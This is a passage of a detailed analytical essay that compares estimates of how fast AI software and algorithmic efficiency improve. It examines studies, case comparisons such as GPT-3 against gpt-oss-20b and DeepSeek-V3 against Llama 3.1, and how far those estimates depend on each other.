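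Growth of 3× a year over six years comes to about 730×. A few post-training techniques, at the usual 5× to 30× each, could produce that total if their gains multiplied fully, though nobody has shown that they do. But Amodei describes the models of 2020 to 2023 as having only "a tiny bit of other training on top" of pre-training. Most of the 730× would then have to come from very little training, or from techniques such as better prompts and tools. The period also ends before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so the 3× does not cover the kind of post-training that matters most today.

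If the policy's two software factors are both right, software progress is 8.4× a year, close to Ho's guess of 10× for all of training. The match is weak evidence, because one factor comes from a study Ho led and the other has no stated basis.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect from July, no longer gives an estimate for post-training. It mentions a 3× improvement in algorithmic efficiency and a 3× increase in compute, but only to illustrate what doubling the pace would mean.

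### Meta's comparison with Llama 4 Maverick

Meta's claim is the best defined of the three about training because it concerns the number of operations, not their cost. Over nine months, the company rebuilt its pre-training methods, changing the architecture, optimization and choice of data. It then trained a series of small models, fitted a scaling law to them and compared the operations needed to reach a given level of performance. It concluded that the new recipe could match Llama 4 Maverick with "over an order of magnitude less compute". Since the claim covers only pre-training, gains from reasoning training don't inflate it.

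Meta had released Maverick about a year earlier, in April 2025, so the claim implies a rate of more than 10× a year. Spreading the same gain over the nine months of rebuilding would give more than 21× a year. But Maverick's recipe must be older than its release, so a year is the more sensible interval and may still be too short.

Whether this rate applies beyond Meta depends on how efficient Maverick was compared with other companies' models. Efficiency varied so widely among the models that Mertens and colleagues studied that a tenfold difference between two models is not unusual, so part of Meta's gain could come from adopting methods that its competitors already used. Meta also says that the new recipe is significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison, which suggests some progress beyond catching up, but it gives no number. If the best of those models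 was already five times more efficient than Maverick, for example, a tenfold gain over Maverick would be only a twofold gain over the best.

Another weakness is that the models were small. In a footnote, Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Meta's gain could shrink in a full-sized run, or it could grow, as the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM did in the retraining experiments. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, points out that Meta has not disclosed the model's size, architecture, training data or methods. Outsiders therefore can't check which would happen.

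Meta is even vaguer about running costs. During reinforcement learning, it penalized Muse Spark for thinking too long. On tests such as AIME, the model first improved by writing more, then learned to solve problems with significantly fewer tokens, and finally improved further by lengthening its answers again. This describes one training run, and because the answers grew longer again at the end, it doesn't imply a lasting fall in the cost of an answer.

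### Whether AI is already speeding up the work

Past rates would be a poor guide to the future if AI systems were now doing much of the research. In his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, "is starting to happen across the industry". The same month, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, its report on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress attributable to AI.

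Both statements can be true because Anthropic defines a doubling strictly. Under version 3.4 of the policy, overall capabilities must progress twice as fast as the company would otherwise expect. Progress must also be twice the fastest rate Anthropic has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. Automated research, rather than more staff or compute, must plausibly be a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

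Doubling here means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, compute and algorithms each improve 3× a year, so effective compute grows 9× a year, and doubling that pace would mean growth of 81×. To reach 81× while compute kept growing at 3×, algorithms would have to improve 27× a year. If AI doubled only the pace of algorithmic progress, from 3× to 9× a year, effective compute would grow 27×, which is 1.5 times the normal pace on a log scale. So Anthropic could correctly report no doubling in a year when the pace of software progress had doubled.

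Anthropic had found the threshold difficult to define in a way that it could apply. In July it also clarified that steady or slowing progress would not meet the threshold, even if it estimated that progress would be dramatically slower without AI. The system card's finding is therefore evidence against runaway acceleration, but much weaker evidence that AI has not raised the yearly rate of software progress.

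Anthropic also reports the share of AI development tasks that Claude "leads", which is not a rate of progress. Using its own models to make the ratings, Anthropic put this share at under 1% in February 2026 and 26% in August. Nathan Calvin cites the 26% figure in criticisms that thezvi reprints. If those tasks had taken 26% of the researchers' time and now took none, the same work would be finished at most 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because Claude may also help with tasks it doesn't lead or make it possible to run more experiments. But as Anthropic notes in its policy, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress.

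The September finding may already be out of date. On 19 November, Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The activation may concern the threshold for automated research, since the Future of Life Institute criticizes Anthropic in the same article for racing towards AI that can build itself.

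Later that month, Amodei postponed the pre-training of Anthropic's next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment standards. According to HuffPost Greece, the company is also moving dozens of employees from model development to security, monitoring and safeguards. Decisions like these slow the pace that Anthropic measures, even if AI is making each remaining researcher faster.

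## Case studies of single models and training recipes

A case study compares two known models, usually an old one and a newer one that does as well or better with less compute. With only two models, a researcher can examine every input closely and often say which changes produced the gain, but errors don't average out. For example, Epoch AI's capabilities index scores gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, at 139.6, with an uncertainty range of 134.5 to 142.7. The width of that range equals seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year.

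One pair can't give a rate for the whole field either, because people write about the pairs with large gains. DistilBERT, Scher's two Qwen models and Meta's Muse Spark all drew attention because the newer model got much more out of its compute. The 41-fold spread in efficiency that Mertens and colleagues found between the 90th and 10th percentiles suggests how large this bias could be. If efficiency followed a bell curve on a log scale with that spread, and software made no progress, the newer model would still be at least ten times as efficient as the older one in about one random pair in eight. In another one in eight, it would be at most a tenth as efficient, but few people would report those pairs.

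A lucky tenfold gain distorts the estimated yearly rate less when the models compared are further apart. It multiplies the rate by 10 if they are one year apart, but by only 1.4 if they are seven years apart.

| Older model | Newer model | Time between them | Fall in compute or cost | Implied yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | nanochat | 7 years | 600× (cost) | 2.5× |
| GPT-3 | gpt-oss-20b | 5.2 years | about 40× to 4,000× | 2× to 5× |
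| GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | 21 months | about 6× | 2.7× |
| Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 | 5 months | 10× | over 200× |
| Gopher | Cerebras-GPT, Pythia | under 2 years | tenfold rise | about 0.3× or less |

### GPT-3 and gpt-oss-20b

Ho's February 2026 essay for Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b. The newer model used about the same training compute but does far better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. From this, Ho derives a rate of software progress of 2× to 5× a year.

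The two compute figures do seem to match. Cottier cites an estimate of 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3. For the newer model, OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives only chip time: 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips for the larger model and almost ten times fewer for the smaller one. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second with 16-bit numbers. If OpenAI achieved 40% of that speed, 210,000 hours would come to

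210,000 × 3,600 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

If training used 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast, the total would be about 6 × 10²³. That difference would change the yearly rate by only 14%, because the models are more than five years apart.

Since the compute is equal, the whole gain shows up as a difference in scores, which Ho converts into compute using the relationship between pre-training compute and MMLU scores among OpenAI's non-reasoning GPT models. This relationship gives the compute that the old methods would have needed to reach the new score, and dividing that by the actual compute gives the gain. If, to use invented numbers, the old model scored 45%, the new one scored 85%, and each tenfold increase in compute added 15 points, the 40-point difference would be worth 40/15, or 2.7, orders of magnitude. That is a gain of about 460×, or 3.3× a year.

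The weakest part of this estimate is again the slope, meaning the number of points added by ten times more compute. A slope of 20 points would imply a total gain of 100×, and a slope of 12 points would imply about 2,200×. Over 5.2 years, these totals equal 2.4× and 4.4× a year. The yearly rate is much more reliable than the total because the interval is so long.

Few tests would allow this comparison. Epoch AI points out that most benchmarks on which GPT-3 got a meaningful score had become too easy by the time of GPT-5. MMLU is nearly too easy as well, since OpenAI's o3 scored 93% on it.

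One advantage of MMLU is that long reasoning helps little. OpenAI reports that gpt-oss-20b scored 80.4% on it at the lowest reasoning setting and 85.3% at the highest. On the 2024 AIME mathematics problems, the same change raised the model's score from 42.1% to 92.1%. In a comparison based on AIME, much of the benefit of longer answers would therefore have been counted as a benefit of training.

Distillation is a bigger problem. According to the abstract of the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, OpenAI trained both models with large-scale distillation, so the chip hours leave out the teacher's compute. Generating training text with a teacher need not take much compute. Epoch AI puts it at about 25% of pre-training compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which relied unusually heavily on such text. Training the teacher takes far more. If including a fair share of that training made gpt-oss-20b's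 compute ten times larger, which would be a harsh adjustment, the rate in the example would still be about 2.1× a year, down from 3.3×. This estimate covers only one test and one developer.

### GPT-2 and nanochat

In January 2026, Karpathy announced that nanochat, his short public codebase for building a small chatbot from scratch, could train a model better than GPT-2 for $73. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes the figures. OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, at $8 an hour each, which comes to about $43,000. Nanochat takes 3.04 hours on a machine with eight H100s that rents for about $24 an hour. The cost fell about 600-fold in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

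Karpathy's target is GPT-2's score of 0.2565 on CORE, an average over 22 tests. In *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100*, he credits the saving to better hardware, software, algorithms and data. Only the part that isn't due to hardware counts as software progress. To estimate the hardware part, Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, uses Epoch AI's estimate that hardware performance per dollar improves by 30% a year, or about 6× over seven years. That leaves 100×, or 1.9× a year, and he suggests how this remainder might be divided among the other factors.

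| Source of the saving | Total | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Learning algorithms | 5× | 1.26× |
| Optimization for the particular chips and setup | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| All four | 600× | 2.5× |

Optimization here means work such as keeping the chips busy, which saves money without reducing the number of operations. Excluding it, algorithms and data account for a 40× gain, or 1.7× a year, which is the figure comparable to estimates of software progress.

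Byrnes chose these numbers to see whether his view of progress could account for the 600×, and he didn't check them in detail. A commenter doubted that optimization had contributed much, because TPUs typically achieve a larger share of their peak speed than GPUs like the H100 (about 95% against 60% for a simple matrix multiplication). If so, algorithms, data or hardware must have contributed more. Byrnes also mentions that newer chips suit Transformers better, which their peak speed per dollar may not fully reflect. The 6× hardware gain comes from a general trend rather than a comparison of the two machines, but even a 12× gain would only lower the remainder from 1.9× to 1.75× a year over the seven years.

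The answer also depends on the date of the comparison. Willison's *nanochat* reports that in October 2025 the code needed about 12 hours on the same kind of machine to slightly outperform GPT-2. That run cost about $290, a saving of 150×, or 2.1× a year. By 14 March 2026 the record was 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarizes code projects. At the same rental price, that run would cost about $40, a saving of almost 1,100×, or 2.7× a year.

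Training time fell sevenfold in five months, a rate that would exceed 100× if it continued for a year. Much of the fall came from bringing a new project up to the standard of existing work. Karpathy says many of the improvements originated in modded-nanoGPT, an older project with a similar aim. Switching to ClimbMix, an Nvidia dataset, alone cut the time from 2.76 to 2.02 hours.

The latest improvements came partly from AI. Apidog, a software company, attributes the records of 1.80 and 1.65 hours to changes that an AI agent found. Together, these changes cut training time by about 18% from the 2.02-hour record. This is a documented case from 2026 of AI improving training efficiency, but the model trains in less than two hours, so an agent can test many ideas with little compute.

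The contributors also measure every change against CORE, which combines 22 tests and did not exist when OpenAI trained GPT-2. They may have found methods that suit those tests better than they suit language in general. According to the documentation on Mintlify, a change has to work across model sizes, so contributors can't overfit the recipe to a single size.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The modded-nanoGPT code comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, which has been running since May 2024. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the same size as the smallest GPT-2. Because the dataset, hardware and target loss are fixed, nobody has to correct for better data or cheaper chips. METR (2026) considers such contests especially useful for comparing AI agents' contributions to AI research with human progress over time.

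The contest still measures time instead of operations. Byrnes notes, for example, that contestants in 2024 made training 9% faster by installing a newer version of PyTorch, the software library the code runs on. The model performed essentially the same calculation, so the record improved without any software progress in the strict sense.

Other steps, including the early switch to a new optimizer called Muon, changed how the model learned. A commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* considers Muon worth about 2×, as much as the move from plain gradient descent to AdamW. The Chinese company Moonshot used a version of Muon to train Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens. This shows that the speedrun can produce methods that work in large runs, although we can't tell from a faster record which of its methods will.

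The twelfth record made another big change, replacing ordinary attention with FlexAttention, which lets programmers skip parts of the calculation efficiently. Another commenter reports that a statistical test placed the largest change in trend at this record. The written analysis comes from Google's Gemini model, so it deserves some caution. On a log-log scale, training time fell with the number of records at a slope of −0.80 before the break and −0.53 after it.

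With those slopes, each doubling of the number of records shortened training time by about 43% at first and by about 31% later. The first twelve records would have made training roughly seven times faster. At the later slope, another sevenfold gain would not come until about the 500th record. The records also came at very uneven intervals, so neither slope converts into a yearly rate.

Byrnes expects returns to diminish like this whenever people optimize for one fixed setup. He guesses that starting from a hasty first version might yield 20×, and starting from a version many months later might still yield 3×, but the gains eventually reach a ceiling. A developer that moves to new chips or a larger model gets a new supply of easy improvements, so the contest's slowdown is weak evidence of a slowdown in the field. The quick gains at the start are equally weak evidence of fast progress.

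### DeepSeek-V3 against Llama 3.1 and GPT-4

When DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, Epoch AI judged it the best open pre-trained model, with a tenth of the training compute of the next best, Llama 3, whose largest version, Llama 3.1 405B, had come out in July. A tenfold reduction in training compute over five months would be equivalent to more than 200× a year.

Epoch AI highlights three improvements that DeepSeek introduced: a form of attention that stores less about earlier tokens, a better mixture-of-experts design, and training the model to predict several tokens ahead. But these probably don't account for the whole tenfold difference. Byrnes raised his estimate of the gain from mixture-of-experts models from 2× to 3× to allow for DeepSeek's version, and the new form of attention mainly saves memory. Much of the remaining difference may reflect Meta's choices. Llama 3.1 405B uses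 all its parameters for every token, and many people already considered it inefficient for its time.

The rate is very different with GPT-4 as the older model. Outside estimates suggest that DeepSeek-V3 used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-4, which OpenAI had released 21 months earlier. That is a reduction of about 2.7× a year. V3 was also better than GPT-4 on many tasks, so the compute needed to match GPT-4 had probably fallen faster. The rates from the two comparisons differ by a factor of about 80, even though both use V3 as the newer model.

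Amodei argued at the time that V3 was roughly on the existing trend. At his rate of 4× a year, V3's tenfold saving over Llama would take 20 months, so V3 was far ahead of the trend by that comparison. With GPT-4 as the baseline, the trend implies a saving of about 12× after 21 months, and V3's sixfold saving and better performance could plausibly add up to that. His claim is reasonable if progress is measured from GPT-4, but someone impressed by DeepSeek would not have chosen that baseline.

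DeepSeek also had a stronger reason than Meta to save compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes efficiency as the main way for developers with little compute to compete with those that have more. A developer with plenty of compute may accept an inefficient training run to release a model sooner. The difference in efficiency between the two kinds of developer therefore reflects how hard each tried to save compute, as well as what the methods of the time allowed.

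### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5 and GPT-4

Each whole-numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models used to take about 100 times more training compute than the one before. But GPT-5 very likely used less than GPT-4.5, its immediate predecessor, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). It still outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, such as coding and search.

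Epoch AI attributes this to reasoning training. Most language models used to take 100 times more compute for pre-training than for post-training. From about September 2024, developers could gain at least as much from tripling post-training compute as from tripling pre-training compute. In Epoch AI's example, GPT-4.5 cost around $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new techniques, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could reach the same performance, reducing the total about ninefold, from $202 million to $22 million.

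The $20 million is not an estimate of GPT-5's cost. The $200 million is also rough, because a footnote puts GPT-4.5's training cost only slightly below Grok 4's $500 million or so. The essay gives no compute figure for either GPT model, and its tenfold saving in pre-training is a rough general estimate for reasoning techniques that varies by benchmark. The evidence that GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5 is fairly strong, but it doesn't show how much less. The models also came out less than six months apart, so any yearly rate calculated from them would be nearly meaningless.

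OpenAI could presumably have made an even better model by applying GPT-5's post-training to GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI lacked the time, the compute for experiments and the training data to do this, and that competition from companies such as Anthropic put it under pressure to release a model soon. GPT-5 is therefore evidence of what the new methods could do on a smaller model, but their benefit at GPT-4.5's scale remained untested.

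The saving applies only to the final training run. Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, because OpenAI's projected spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. A developer also can't keep repeating this saving, because once post-training is a large part of the budget, tripling it means nearly tripling the whole budget. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to take more compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5.

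Comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4 gives a longer interval. Epoch AI notes that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute. Suppose that GPT-5 did too. On the Rosetta Stone scale it is 1.05 units more capable than GPT-4, and the average slope from Meta's model families is 0.168, so the increase in effective compute is

exp(1.05/0.168) ≈ 520×.

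If at most 3× of this gain came from more compute, software contributed at least 170× in 29 months, or almost 9× a year. Few other cases concern both the frontier and a single developer. However, the slope comes from Meta's models, and a slope of 0.20 instead of 0.168 would lower the rate to about 6×. Part of the gain also comes from the extra compute GPT-5 uses to reason before it answers.

### Gopher, an older model that needed less compute

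Newer models do not always need less compute. In the HellaSwag comparison in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Gopher (2021) needed about a tenth as much compute as Cerebras-GPT and Pythia (both 2023) for the same performance. Even if the models were released two full years apart, the compute needed would have risen 3.2× a year.

This case is less likely to be a fluke than a comparison of two single models, because each of the three is a family of models in several sizes that share one recipe, so the commenter could compare whole curves. According to the commenter, none of the families used distillation or data resembling the benchmark. DeepMind trained Gopher using the older, less efficient rule for balancing model size against data, while Cerebras-GPT followed the corrected one, so DeepMind must have had another advantage that more than made up for this.

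DeepMind's dataset included 2.7 terabytes of news as well as the extra books that Byrnes pointed to. The Pile, which was used to train Cerebras-GPT and Pythia, seems to have included news articles only from general web pages. Better-tuned settings or unpublished methods could also explain the result. The commenter believes that the makers of Cerebras-GPT and Pythia made no obvious mistakes and were simply behind where DeepMind was in 2021.

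This gap reflects a difference between developers rather than a decline in software between 2021 and 2023. The tenfold gap between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 is also a difference between developers, but it is easy to mistake for fast progress because the later model is the more efficient one. The Gopher evidence is limited to one common-sense benchmark and a commenter's own plot. But if a developer with Gopher's advantages had published its data and methods in 2023, anyone tracking public models would have recorded a tenfold gain that was already two years old.

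## How far the estimates agree and how independent they are

Rates calculated from single pairs of models range from below 1× to over 200× a year. Retraining experiments and studies of many models agree more closely. Seven of the eleven central rates below lie between 2× and 4× a year.

| Estimate | Yearly rate | Range | Period | What falls | Main data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 1.7× | none given | 2012–2019 | Training compute for AlexNet's accuracy | Own training runs |
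| Erdil and Besiroglu | 2.5× | 1.4× to 8× | 2012–2022 | Training compute for image classification | Published ImageNet results |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.5× to 64× | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute for predicting text | Published results |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 2× to 50× | mostly 2023–2025 | Training compute for many benchmarks | Benchmark scores, Epoch AI's compute estimates |
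| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 1.9× to 37× | 2019–2025 | Training compute for a time horizon | METR's horizons, Epoch AI's compute trend |
| Mertens and colleagues | 3.5× | 2.3× to 11× | 2022–2025 | Training compute for an MMLU-Pro score | Hugging Face's leaderboard |
| Scher | 16× (median) | 2× to 200× | 2023–2025 | Least training compute for a score | Epoch AI's compute estimates, Artificial Analysis scores |
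| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | 3.2× | 1.5× to 6.8× | 2024–2025 | Cost of running a model | Artificial Analysis prices, Epoch AI's token counts |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | 2.1× | 1.8× to 2.6× | 2012–2023 | Pre-training compute at the frontier | Own small runs, extrapolated |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | 1.6× | none given | 2019–2025 | Pre-training compute for easy benchmarks | Own small runs |
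| Amodei | 4× | none given | January 2025 | Cost of training | Unpublished |

The ranges in this table measure different things, so a narrower range does not mean a more reliable estimate. Scher's is an 80% interval for a forecast of about 20×. Mertens and colleagues' range allows only for uncertainty about the effect of compute, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues' range comes from varying the gap between two fitted exponents. Ho sees no straightforward way to compare that retraining study with the other estimates, which ignore scale-dependence.

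### The argument from convergence

In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho admits that some problems with the estimates may be devastating, but he still sees a decent case for several-fold progress per year. The estimates come from different approaches and all suggest that such rapid rates are possible, and he doubts "that's just a coincidence". He adds that Amodei's guess and the comparison of GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b also suggest rapid progress.

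Every range in the table contains 2.5× a year, but the ranges are so wide that this agreement leaves the rate largely unsettled. Without the retraining study, every range contains all the rates from 2.3× to 6.8×. Over five years, a rate of 2.3× would reduce the compute needed about 64-fold, while 6.8× would reduce it about 14,500-fold.

Agreement is also worth less if the studies tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that n estimates have errors of the same typical size, and that any two errors have a correlation of ρ. Their average is then as accurate as the average of

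n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent estimates. Five estimates with uncorrelated errors count as five. If the correlation is 0.5, they count as only 1.7. Nobody has measured ρ for these studies, but they have enough in common that it is probably well above zero.

### What the studies share

Many of the estimates rely on Epoch AI's data. Scher and the 2025 study by Ho and colleagues both use Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. Whitfill and colleagues subtract its figure for compute growth, 4.5× a year, to find what software contributed. Even Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, who trained their own models, used the trend in Epoch AI's database to decide how far to extrapolate.

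Suppose these compute estimates are right for 2023 models but miss half the compute of 2025 models, perhaps because they leave out reasoning training. Correcting the error would lower both rates by a factor of √2, from 6× to 4.2× and from 16× to 11×. Comparing the two studies would not reveal the error, because it affects both rates by the same factor.

The highest rates have the least independent support, because the studies that depend least on Epoch AI's compute estimates mostly give lower ones. The three sets of retraining experiments give 1.6× to 2.1×, and Mertens and colleagues, who calculated most of their compute figures themselves, get 3.5×. The retraining experiments also leave out post-training, so this difference doesn't show that Epoch AI's data inflate the rate.

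The studies also share authors. Ho led two of them and wrote the essay that cites their agreement as evidence. Erdil and Besiroglu wrote the study of image classifiers and then joined Ho on the 2024 study of language models. Neil Thompson, an economist at MIT, co-wrote that 2024 study, both papers led by Gundlach, and the paper by Mertens and colleagues. Shah, who criticized Scher's method, is an author of the 2025 study that Scher compared his results with. In his essay, Ho thanks Scher, Whitfill and Gundlach for their feedback.

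These researchers criticize each other in public, and Whitfill's objection to the 2024 study is the most damaging anyone has made. The overlap among them matters more for what they choose to study. One of Gundlach's co-authors, commenting on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, says that their retraining paper "seeks to account for Epoch's estimates" for 2012 to 2023. Researchers who set out to explain a known total may stop looking for missing factors once they get close to it. In this case, the later revision halved their total, moving it further from Epoch's estimates, which is some evidence against that worry.

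Fewer of the studies assume that all developers have equally good software in a given year. The 2024 study and the study of image classifiers do, as does the regression that gave 20× in the 2025 study. The main estimates by Ho and colleagues in 2025 and by Whitfill and colleagues avoid the assumption by measuring the effect of compute within families of models, and Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between developers. Whitfill writes in a summary of his note, *Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, that the resulting bias is a broad problem, and that it reached a factor of four in either direction in a simple simulation. Unlike an error in the compute data, this bias need not push every study the same way, since better developers may use more compute in one dataset and less in another.

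### How the 3× figure spreads

Scher calls the 2024 study "the canonical paper", and other writers often treat its result as fact. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites one 2024 study for its estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 2× to 6× a year. That range matches the 95% interval in the preprint by Ho and colleagues (1.8× to 6.3×), not the much wider ranges in their conference version.

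The *International AI Safety Report* projects the same rate to 2030, alongside a 125-fold increase in the compute for the largest training runs. Four years at 2× to 6× per year would multiply efficiency by 16 to 1,300, so effective compute would grow 2,000-fold to about 160,000-fold. This projection applies a pre-training rate measured up to 2023 to years when post-training matters much more.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) also gives 3× a year, but for matching AlexNet on image classification. It cites Hernandez and Brown, who found 1.7×, and Erdil and Besiroglu, who found 2.5×. It also mentions the newer 6× estimate. It combines software progress with growth in hardware and investment to get a "conservative" 10× a year for effective compute. *The Closing Window* cites the 2024 study, Scher's analysis and a 2026 work by Ho for its range of 3× to 60×. If Ho's work is his essay for Epoch AI, it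 is largely a review of the other two and adds little independent evidence.

A reader who sees 3× in several such documents may think that several groups measured it. There is less evidence that the figure has biased the measurements themselves. Scher started from 3× and found much faster progress, while the retraining experiments found slower progress. Epoch AI no longer gives the figure much prominence. The November 2026 update of its *Trends in AI* names software efficiency as a driver of progress but gives no rate.

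### Byrnes's three matching figures

Byrnes opens his essay with three claims that imply similar halving times. The 2024 study gives 8 months, Amodei's 4× a year gives 6 months, and the 3× fall in running costs gives about 7½ months. Byrnes argues that "three totally different stories" lie behind these figures, so their close agreement does not make the conclusion solid.

He thinks the first figure mostly reflects the advantage of Transformers and better-balanced training, which grew as budgets rose, and that the second probably counts some hardware gains as software. He thinks the third is right but applies to running costs and comes mainly from distillation. If he is right, the figures agree by coincidence.

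One commenter doubted his account of the first figure. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only increased compute, a 2023 model would do no better than a 2019 model with the same compute. The 2024 study includes many models of different sizes from those years, so in principle its formula should then find no software progress after the switch. The commenter added that compute and release date rise together so closely that the results are very noisy.

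Byrnes replied that he was saying the results of Epoch AI's procedure are easy to misread, not accusing Epoch AI of a mistake. The commenter's point is sound if the formula can separate the effect of time from that of compute. But the preferred formula uses the same exponents for LSTMs and Transformers. If Transformers gain more from compute, their extra improvement can show up in the fit as an effect of later dates. It is unclear how much of the 3× arises this way.

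The objection that the three figures measure different quantities doesn't depend on Byrnes's explanations. One figure is for pre-training compute, one is for the cost of training, and one is for the cost of running a model. Some improvements, such as a better architecture, lower all three quantities, so the figures should be related. But developers can trade running costs against training compute, so a rate of 3× for one quantity is weak support for 3× for another.

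### Tadepalli's pooled estimate

Tadepalli, a researcher at the AI governance organization GovAI, reached his estimate for running efficiency by pooling the study of prices with three studies of training.

| Source | Rate (log points a year) | Yearly factor | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running costs at a fixed GPQA Diamond score | 1.17 | 3.2× | 1/2 |
| Pre-training compute, 2024 study of language models | 0.99 | 2.7× | 1/6 |
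| Scale-independent part of the retraining study | 0.09 | 1.09× | 1/6 |
| Training compute for image classification | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1/6 |

The weighted average is

1.17/2 + (0.99 + 0.09 + 0.92)/6 ≈ 0.92,

or about 2.5× a year. Tadepalli gives a 95% range of 0.42 to 2.02, which is 1.5× to 7.5×. He favours the price study because it measures running costs, but limits its weight because it covers few open models over a short period. The other three cover about a decade and measure operations directly.

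The weights matter because, in his model, AI progress can keep accelerating with fixed chips and staff only if efficiency grows faster than the research workforce has been growing. He puts that workforce growth at 0.86 log points a year, and his pooled rate is 1.07 times as high. A second condition concerns the share of research tasks that AI can do. The other rows below use his inputs with different choices.

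| Version of the pool | Log points a year | Yearly factor | Ratio to the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadepalli's weights | 0.92 | 2.5× | 1.07 |
| Equal weights | 0.79 | 2.2× | 0.92 |
| Without the scale-independent part, equal weights | 1.03 | 2.8× | 1.19 |
| Without it, his other weights scaled up | 1.08 | 3.0× | 1.26 |
| Retraining study's frontier rate (2.1×) in its place | 1.03 | 2.8× | 1.19 |

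The yearly factor varies only between 2.2× and 3.0×, but that is enough to move the result across the threshold.

The figure of 0.09 accounts for most of this, and it measures something different from the others because it leaves out the switch to Transformers and better-balanced training, which the 2024 study counts. Tadepalli is asking what happens when the stock of chips stops growing, and improvements that need ever larger training runs would then stop helping. That could justify using 0.09, but in a separate scenario with a low rate. An average of 0.09 and 0.99 fits neither a world where training runs keep growing nor one where they stop.

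This disagreement between the sources does not widen the pool's range either, because Tadepalli averages the uncertainty within each source and centres it on the pooled rate. As a result, the 0.09 falls far below his 95% range, although it is one of his four inputs. If one instead picked a source at random, using his weights, and then drew a rate from that source's own uncertainty, the 95% range would run from about 1.07× to 12× a year.

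The choice of sources matters even more than the weights. Only the price study covers the years after 2023, and none of the four measures training compute for recent benchmarks. Elsewhere in the same model, Tadepalli uses Whitfill and colleagues' rate of 1.27 log points (about 3.5×) to work out how much software contributes to growing time horizons, but he leaves it out of the pool. Adding that rate, the 2025 study's 6× and Scher's median of 16× to the pool, and weighting all seven estimates equally, would raise the average from 2.2× to 3.6×.

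The authorship of his four sources also overlaps. Gundlach led two of them, and Thompson is an author of three.

### Overall judgements

Some researchers have given a best guess instead of a formula. Ho guesses 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×, for all training including post-training. He gives no calculation and suggests that the number might easily change. He seems to go above 3× mainly because the published studies miss some of the gains from post-training. He also thinks progress may have sped up.

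Eli Lifland, a forecaster who worked on *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, estimated 6.3× in May 2025. He drew on studies of text prediction and general-knowledge tests, which suggested roughly 2.5× to 3.5× a year, and on mathematics and coding tests, which suggested more than 10×. Comparisons between successive Qwen models with similar compute gave about 4×. He settled on 4× overall, giving most weight to general abilities.

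Lifland then raised the rate by a third on a log scale, because some innovations help more in larger training runs:

4^(4/3) = 4 × 4^(1/3) ≈ 6.3.

He was highly uncertain about the size of this adjustment and cites no measurement of it. Without the adjustment, his estimate would be 4×. He also excluded distillation where he could, because he wanted a rate for frontier models, whereas Ho's 10× has no such restriction.

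Lifland's estimate isn't independent of Ho's views either. He used the 2024 study and checked his result against an informal estimate from Ho, who thought at the time that software contributed about half of all progress. With compute growing 4.5× a year, that implies software progress of 4.5× a year too. Ho's guess of 10× came nine months later, after Scher's analysis, which Ho credits with inspiring his essay.

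Byrnes's guess of about 1.3× a year is much lower than both, but it covers only refinements to the core learning algorithm and excludes better data, methods for handling long texts, and reasoning training. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* found a similar 1.24× a year for model recipes alone.

Multiplying the parts gives a rough test of whether the two views are consistent. If core algorithms give 1.3× a year and filtered data gives the 1.5× measured in that experiment, together they give about 2×. To reach Ho's 10×, everything else would have to contribute another 5× or so a year, which is about 26× over two years. The first reasoning models brought a gain of around 10×, which would cover about 70% of that 26× on a log scale. Synthetic text, expert-written answers and gains that appear only in large runs could plausibly supply the rest.

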